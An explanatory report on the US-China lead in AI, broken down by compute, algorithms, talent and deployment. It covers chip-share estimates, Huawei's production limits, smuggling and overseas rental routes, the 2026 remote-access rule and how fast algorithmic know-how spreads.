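# The four parts of a national lead in AI (compute, algorithms, talent and deployment) and the safety measures that rest on them

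## What is a national lead in AI made of?

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is one country's advantage over another in building or using AI systems. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, and the size and direction of the lead depend on the measure. In 2026 analysts credit the United States with roughly ten times China's AI computing power, but the best American models are only months ahead. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate from the research company Epoch AI that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months. China leads in installing industrial robots, with 51.1 percent of the world's new ones in 2023, according to *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025).

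All of these figures can be right, because they describe different things. Chips, know-how and skilled people are inputs to AI. Months describe capability, or how good the resulting models are, and robots are one form of use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines a nation's competitiveness in AI as how well it "develops or deploys" the technology compared with other nations, so a country could be ahead in developing AI and behind in deploying it. People also disagree about the goal. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that companies and governments may be racing to put AI to work in the economy, to build robots, or to create an artificial general intelligence with human-like abilities.

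### How a model comes about

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. To train a text model, a computer takes a passage of human writing, uses the current weights to predict the next word, compares its guess with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next guess closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes how OpenAI built its text generator GPT-3 this way. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and ran high-performance computers for days to set some 175 billion weights.

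Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Training compute is the computation used to build a model. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes compute every time somebody asks a question, so the amount needed grows with the number of users.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. A developer may keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. A rival without the weights can still benefit from a stronger model through distillation, which means asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Heim told Ostrovsky that without distillation he would expect a wider gap between American and Chinese models. Ostrovsky also mentions that when users asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to identify itself, it answered that it was ChatGPT.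 This is weak evidence of distillation, since ChatGPT's output is all over the web and can end up in anybody's training data.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. One way to raise it is the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model's weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the model keeps the capacity of a large system but runs with the compute of a smaller one. Chinese developers have relied heavily on this design to compensate for scarce chips and capital, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with a tenth of its rival's training compute and twice the efficiency has a fifth of its rival's effective compute, so greater efficiency can substantially reduce the advantage of having more chips.

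### The four dimensions

A country can lead in AI compute, algorithms, talent or deployment (the use of AI across its economy and state). Many writers call the spread of that use diffusion. Compute, algorithms and talent together produce a capability lead, which analysts express as how many months the leader's best model is ahead of the rival's. The four parts differ in who holds them and how a rival can acquire them.

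| Dimension | Usual unit | Who holds it | Copy? | Buy or rent? | Steal? | Deny? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | H100-equivalents (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip) | Mostly large companies | No, short of building chip factories | Both | By smuggling | Yes, through export controls |
| Algorithms | Factor by which a method cuts the compute for a given result | Companies and their staff; nobody, once published | Yes | Partly, by hiring | Yes | Only while secret |
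| Talent | Headcount, often of authors at leading conferences | The individuals | No, but a country can train its own | By hiring | No | In part, through visa and travel rules |
| Deployment | None agreed: share of firms using AI, revenue, robots | Firms, agencies, households | Slowly, by imitation | The tools, but not the reorganized work | No | Only the foreign tools |

Compute is the easiest of the four parts to count, but published estimates still differ. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite a Chinese government institute that puts China at 39 percent of global "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States at 31 percent. The two counts presumably include different chips, and a total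 that combines weak chips with strong ones is a poor guide to who can train the best model.

Export controls are legal limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, and the United States has restricted sales of both to China. The buyer's government can also block imports. After Washington announced looser rules for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, according to press reports that Ostrovsky cites. A company can also rent chips located in another country, and these don't appear in its own country's import figures.

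Know-how is much harder to hold on to. Noema's December 2024 essay *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* argues that open models, espionage and the movement of staff will make any algorithmic edge "fleeting at best", and it also doubts the hardware lead. This forecast covers only what a rival can read, steal or hire away. Skill at running a huge training job without mishap comes partly from experience, and it spreads more through people than through papers.

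A count of AI talent should distinguish between roles. *The Weakest Link*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates research scientists, who come up with new methods, from research engineers, who build the software for experiments, data center engineers, who keep large numbers of chips working together, and product engineers, who turn a model into something people will use. Product engineers matter mainly to deployment. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to programmers in 2020, but mass use began only in late 2022, when the company released ChatGPT, a simple chat window on its technology, which passed a million users in five days. Talent and compute may also become harder to separate, because if AI systems come to do most of the research themselves (automated AI R&D), a country could use chips to make up for a shortage of researchers.

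Which country leads in deployment can depend on the measure. Qian and Liu report that 83 percent of Chinese enterprises regularly use generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, but that the United States leads in end-to-end automation and redesigned processes, 24 percent to 19. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, prefers to measure revenue, which he told Ostrovsky "is people paying for things they find useful". But revenue favors expensive American products and doesn't count a free Chinese model that a factory runs on its own machines.

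### The AI triad, data and electricity

Most policy writing starts from an older scheme with three parts, computing power, algorithms and data, which Buchanan named the AI triad. He summarized it in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and Buchanan offered the division to policymakers as a guide to where a state might act. The scheme influenced policy. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled that he and others entered the Biden administration convinced that computing power was important, and spent 2021 and 2022 getting the chip export controls into place. According to the interview's introduction, which *Ben Buchanan on AI* reproduces, however, leadership in compute "buys the U.S. time, not safety", and it fades without energy,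 enforcement and adoption inside government.

The triad explains how a model is made. It leaves out deployment and includes people only implicitly, as engineers. Qian and Liu begin with the triad but compare the two countries on computing infrastructure, models and algorithms, scientific output, and application instead. These categories are close to the four dimensions used here, with scientific output in place of talent.

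Data is part of the triad, but this report counts it under algorithms. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study, instead treats data as a separate pillar and credits China with the lead in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar case. It counts at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data against American firms and around five against Chinese ones, and points out that many Chinese websites block foreign visitors while American sites stay open to Chinese scrapers. But the group's breakdown of training suggests why data fits under algorithms. Pretraining, which gives a model its general knowledge, takes trillions of tokens of raw text, much of it on the open web. Fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, takes millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning, which improves reasoning by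 trial and reward, takes millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments to practice in. Skilled teams make the curated examples and practice environments, so having them depends largely on know-how. Counting data this way does, however, obscure China's legal advantage.

Electricity belongs with compute because a country can use only as many chips as it can power. Americans for Responsible Innovation says AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input", which is nearly exact for chips and power. By the group's figures, American data centers used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, against about 140 in China, though China's total electricity consumption is around double the American one. China has the power but lacks the chips, so its surplus adds little for now, but it would matter a great deal if China had more chips. The weakest-input rule does not apply to chips and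 algorithms, because their contributions multiply and better methods can partly make up for missing hardware.

### One score for a country

Several institutions combine all of this into a single number. The best known comes from Stanford's AI Index team, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full. The team scores 36 countries on 42 indicators. On each indicator, the lowest country gets 0, the highest gets 100, and the rest get proportional scores in between. A weighted average of the indicators gives a score for each of eight pillars, and a weighted average of the pillars gives the country's overall score. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. In a more recent edition they scored 78.6 and 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*.

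Four senior members of the Stanford team chose the weights, and the tool uses the median of their choices. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings depend heavily on the weights, and the public version, Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, lets visitors change them. The choice of indicators matters as much, and changing the weights cannot make up for a poor choice. For compute, the team counts supercomputers on a public list, which is a poor guide to the AI chips that companies own. It left out the share of businesses using AI because the surveys covered too few countries. Rosenbach and colleagues have a pillar for computing power but none for adoption, and they measure human capital by the number of high-impact publications.

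Li and Yin's index has seven dimensions, and a country's total score is the sum of its points across them.

| Dimension | Maximum | United States | China | US margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 | +3.6 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 | +3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 9.98 | +2.9 |
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 | +1.0 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.03 | 8.72 | +0.3 |
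| AI for science | 10 | 7.15 | 6.91 | +0.2 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |
| Total | 100 | 68.1 | 59.4 | +8.7 |

The American lead of 8.7 points owes as much to policy and governance as to industry, partly because American legislators have passed so many AI laws. The scoring has no row for compute, and it counts China's industrial robots towards social impact, along with mobile payments. The weights are also subjective. If the ten points for policy and half of the twenty for industry were moved to social impact, China would lead by about 2.4 on Li and Yin's own figures.

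The correct weights depend on what the score is for. An official deciding whether to license chip sales needs to know about compute. Someone asking how long American developers could stop without losing the lead needs the gap in months, and a power company worried about AI-assisted hacking needs to know how well it uses AI to defend itself. None of them can get this from a total of 68.1 to 59.4. A different purpose can even reverse the ranking. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, a trade-press opinion piece, aims to measure who can turn AI into productive capacity. It puts China first and the United States tenth, while granting that America dominates frontier models and compute.

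JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) handles the problem better. It keeps seven dimensions separate and distinguishes the enablers of leadership, such as hardware and energy, from its indicators. The bank's analysts still conclude that the United States has a meaningful but fragile lead, and they say that the scorecard behind this verdict rests on qualitative judgment. Their account of the two countries' strategies is more useful. The United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage, and China is betting on cheap, good-enough models in wide use. If the analysts are right, a single score combines progress toward two different goals.

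### Whose lead it is

Governments talk about national leads, but companies own most of the chips and model weights. A company's lead is the distance between its best model and the best model of any competitor, domestic or foreign. A country's lead is the distance between its best model and the rival country's best. The leading company can be weeks ahead of its nearest competitor while its country is months ahead of the rival. Computing power can also be highly concentrated. The Carnegie Endowment finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and the AI company Anthropic share.

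An analyst must also decide whether to assign such a site to a country by its location, its owner's nationality, or the nationality of whoever rents it. Rosenbach and colleagues face this problem with the United Arab Emirates, which looks weak on measured investment but controls substantial computing power through the Emirati company G42.

JPMorganChase expects companies' fortunes to follow their country's more and more closely. But a company's lead and a national lead can differ in pause capacity, which is how long a leader can stop or slow its most advanced development before a rival catches up. A single American company that stops alone may lose its place to another American company within weeks, which leaves the national lead unchanged. If every American developer stops, the national lead starts to shrink, and how long they can wait depends on how fast the best Chinese developer is moving.

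## How large is the lead in chips and training compute, and what could end it?

How long American developers could wait without falling behind their Chinese competitors depends partly on how much more computing power they have. Published estimates range from a modest Chinese lead to an American lead of about 25 to 1, mostly because analysts count different things. Some count all computers and others only AI chips, which they may sort by maker, location or owner.

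Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the connections between chips, all of which affect how much work a chip does in practice.

### What each estimate counts

Epoch AI tracks where AI chips end up, mainly through customs records. It can do this because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to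 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which uses Epoch's figures. China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, more than its share of compute, because its average chip is much weaker.

The ratio is smaller when chips are counted by where they are in use. Epoch AI estimated that China had 15 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, about a fifth of the American share. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are therefore a lower bound.

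The ratio is larger when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in the leading AI chips, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent. The ratio between these shares is close to the figure of roughly 16 in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which argues that the United States can afford to slow down. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the same ratio for training compute to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that it would amount to a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers did no distillation.

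Epoch's 5 percent and 10 percent figures are compatible. The 5 percent is an ownership figure that covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips mainland customers bought. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, almost 4 percent of the world total of 17.1 million (Stanford HAI, 2026). The ownership figure likely leaves these chips out, which would explain most of the gap. Probably neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

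Chinese figures put the two countries much closer together. According to the state newspaper Global Times (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a 2026 conference that China has 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 percent. He said China's share will reach 30 percent by 2030. The newspaper does not define capacity, but Wu presumably includes the ordinary servers that run websites and government databases. Even so, he claims less for China than the Chinese government institute does, which puts China ahead in "intelligent" computing by 39 percent to 31.

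Measured as a ratio, the US lead over China is largest in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

| What the analyst counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing capacity, 2026 (Wu) | 46% | 21% | About 2 |
| AI clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 |
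| AI compute by destination, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 13 or more |
| Output in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | 23 million H100-equivalents | 880,000 | About 25 |

What Chinese developers can train today depends on all the chips they own, smuggle or rent. By that measure, the ratio is between six and fourteen, and ten is a fair round figure. Chip production becomes the relevant measure if China ever has to rely on its own factories.

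A national total also doesn't show how widely the chips are scattered, which matters because developers train their largest models on big clusters. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Comparisons of peak computing power probably understate the American advantage in running models. Epoch's inference index estimates how many long tasks for AI agents (systems that work through many steps on their own) a chip can serve at once, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as computing power. On this index, one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, equals eight H200s from the generation before. Blackwell chips make up about 73 percent of the world's capacity for such work but only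 50 percent of its peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Epoch's work. However, when Epoch tested the index on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

### Why China makes so few AI chips

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's weights and supply them fast enough to keep the logic die busy. China has trouble making both parts.

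Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, using lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of the advanced machines. Export controls keep these out of China, and Epoch does not expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the density that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC achieves for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports yields (the share of chips that work) below 50 percent at SMIC, against 90 percent at TSMC.

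Memory is the tighter limit for now. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other, and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity. The US Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling exports of certain HBM in December 2024. By then, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

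Huawei's production plan for 2026 reflects the shortage. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch expects, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use HBM that was stockpiled or was smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The strongest model, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage in output would be nearly 200-fold instead of 25-fold.

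Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease, with the difference in usable HBM shrinking from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028. But it expects Nvidia's chips to improve so quickly that Huawei's output would still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia would have made in 2028.

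Huawei does better on some other measures. To make up for its weaker chips, it links more of them together than Nvidia does, with 384 in a system already on sale and 8,192 in one due in late 2026. Its 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which limits many inference tasks. Huawei may already match Nvidia in memory bandwidth per dollar. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

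Ascend chips have done less well in actual use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch blames software that is years behind Nvidia's, but thinks heavy use by Chinese developers could improve that software faster than the specifications suggest.

### How American chips reach Chinese developers

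If Chinese developers had only Chinese chips, the ratio in access would be much closer to the ratio in production. They get other chips by buying them under license, smuggling them, having foreign foundries make them for front companies, and renting them abroad.

Licensed sales could become the largest of these. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth, including the H200. The Bureau presented the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's figures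 support this, because an H200 has the same official processing power as an H100, and three million of them would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Sales also depend on China, which initially blocked the H200.

Smuggling is poorly documented, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, one based on allegations that chips were diverted from the legal supply chain and the other on the dealers who sell such chips in China. The two ranges overlapped substantially. The combined estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and the median would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Trade statistics are consistent with smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis goes further and says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted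 Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Documented cases of chip diversion are far smaller than the estimates. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million in total, or a few hundred chips at $40,000 each. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, but the estimates of hundreds of thousands of chips still rest largely on inference.

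Much of Huawei's earlier production relied on dies that foundries made for its shell companies. Blablová and Rahman report that TSMC made more than two million logic dies for these companies after the controls came in. In one case, the Chinese firm Sophgo had placed the order, and engineers who took the chips apart found that they matched Huawei's. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, reported the matter and maintains that it complied with all regulations. Like the memory stockpile, a stockpile of dies runs out, which is one reason Huawei now depends on SMIC.

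Until recently, renting was the easiest route. The controls covered shipments of chips, including shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed (Crowell & Moring, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute as of November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and its April estimate of the overall share was more than a third. Most of the rented capacity that Epoch tracks is in three data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

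Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot AI used this route to train Kimi K3, partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". Chinese developers do seem to use such chips somewhere. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of training on Blackwell chips, which these companies can only rent or smuggle. This does not establish where Moonshot trained Kimi K3. The controls also did not cover renting from a Thai operator at the time, so the accusation, even if true, would not by itself prove a violation.

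### The Megaspeed affair and the rental rule

It can be hard to tell a chip rental business from a smuggling one, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows. Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. ChinaTalk puts its purchases at $7.5 billion or more and reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed. China rejects the allegation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have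 asked for records on whether officials mishandled the case.

Days after the resignation, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective November 19, that treats large-scale rental much like a sale. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives companies with a Chinese parent more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with an exemption for American buyers whose suppliers report them. The rule ends the self-certification that had let foundries clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a license, and TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk relays.

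How much compute the rule removes will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will delay China's frontier compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would set China back by five or six months in compute, and by less in capability. But officials will review licenses case by case without stated criteria. The rule does not yet cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent in Virginia. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos or products for users. One company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, provides 69 percent of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest Johor sites. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, Chinese companies could keep using much of the Johor capacity.

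The market reacted to the rule before anyone could test its enforcement. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the rule, and expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run finished models abroad. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures. Nvidia had already told data center operators that non-Chinese companies must account for 51 percent of their business. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* calls the effect of that limit unclear.

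Congress may put some of this into law. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict adversaries' use of American chips through cloud services. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress close the remaining gaps in chip controls and work with allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The equipment controls may matter more in the long run, because they limit how many chips China can make itself.

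### Electricity

China's larger electricity supply can partly make up for Huawei's weaker chips, since a company with enough cheap power can run many inefficient chips in place of a few efficient ones. Heffernan judges that China is catching up fastest in models and in electricity for AI.

But for now China has too few chips to need much of that power. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, all of Huawei's 2026 output would need less than two gigawatts. ChinaTalk puts expected American data center capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of the year. Better chips also let the United States do more computing with the same power. Nvidia claims Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

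America's problem is building power plants, grid connections and data centers quickly enough. Fist and colleagues list electricity and construction among the things Congress must secure to extend the lead, and they worry that a political backlash could bring broad bans on new data centers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, and assumes that this share will rise only to around 15 percent by 2031. China's power surplus would matter much more in the 2030s if Chinese firms had built advanced lithography machines by then.

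### How fast the ratio could change

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that pace, about 70 percent of all capacity is less than a year old, so a lead built up over several years protects a country very little unless it keeps getting a large share of the newest chips.

Epoch's figures allow a rough calculation. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output would raise that by 44 percent. If American capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and China gets only Huawei's chips, the American lead grows from tenfold to about 23-fold within a year. If China also gets three million H200s, the lead ends the year at about 11-fold. The calculation leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, smuggling and rental, so 23-fold is too high for a forecast.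 Until about 2030, the size of the lead depends more on what Washington permits and enforces, and on what Beijing lets in, than on Huawei. Growth may also be slowing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With slower growth, the lead would grow or shrink more slowly.

A war or blockade around Taiwan could change the American lead much more abruptly. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip in the world, so the American lead in production is a lead in what Taiwanese factories make for American customers. Epoch estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as that of the United States. In AI, however, the United States would lose most of its new chips, while SMIC could go on making Huawei's if it still had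 foreign equipment and parts. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and with them a large lead, but that lead would stop growing.

Short of such a shock, the lead in chips is harder to erode than a lead in ideas. Many people can use a published method at once, but a chip does one user's work at a time. Governments can count chips and refuse to ship them, which also makes them useful in negotiations. Someone who stole the complete design of a Blackwell chip would still need ASML's machines, a supply of HBM and a foundry with years of practice. Huawei already knows it can work around its poor transistor density by stacking layers of logic. Its first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to use the same technique.

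## How quickly does algorithmic know-how reach a rival?

An American lead in methods lasts until Chinese developers learn those methods or find equally good ones. How long that takes depends on the kind of know-how.

Algorithmic know-how is what a developer must know to turn chips into a capable model. It includes the architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model) and the training recipe, such as how large to make the model for a given amount of data. It also includes curated data, environments for reinforcement learning, and the engineering skill to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips. A paper can describe an architecture completely, but a recipe involves many settings that companies rarely publish, and engineering skill spreads mainly when engineers change jobs.

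### How fast methods improve

Analysts measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation developers need each year to train a model of the same capability. In 2024 a group led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed fell about threefold a year, based on models released from 2012 to 2023. That estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

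Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the capability of finished models instead. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability scale, and assumed that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in each of three generations of its Llama series. They could then work out *b* for every other model. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

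The factor is very uncertain because *k* is. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A low *k* means extra compute improves capability only a little, so algorithms account for more of the improvement in the equation. On the central estimate, algorithms account for a little over half of the capability that the best models gain each year, and growth in training compute accounts for the rest.

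Both figures describe developers at the frontier. To measure how quickly a follower can match a capability that somebody else has already reached, an analyst can pick a level of capability and track the fall in the least training compute any model has used to reach it. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found that this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Similarly, one of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released 7.5 months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute.

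Part of the difference is real, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data. But some of it comes from how it is measured. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and newer models often do more computation for each answer, which a count of training compute misses. Followers also seem to catch up faster when the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed. Removing two suspected cases of this, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, lowered the average from about 60 to 44 and left the median at 16. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200, so catch-up is probably much faster than threefold a year, but how much faster is unknown.

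| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly saving in compute | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 work on pretraining | Pretraining only, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 15 months |
| Catch-up analysis | The cheapest model at each level, distilled or not | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

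The last column, derived from the central figures, gives the time until a developer with a tenth of the compute could match a given model, though the leader will have built a better one by then.

### Papers, products and open weights

Publication is the simplest way for know-how to spread, and it helps both sides. DeepSeek, for example, published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and American companies can use the technique too.

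A rival can also learn a great deal from seeing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab makes a breakthrough, others work hard to repeat it. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with limited public information about how it worked, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.

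The most important recent case is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024, and within months several other developers had reasoning models, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for o1, 4 × 10²⁵, is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o.

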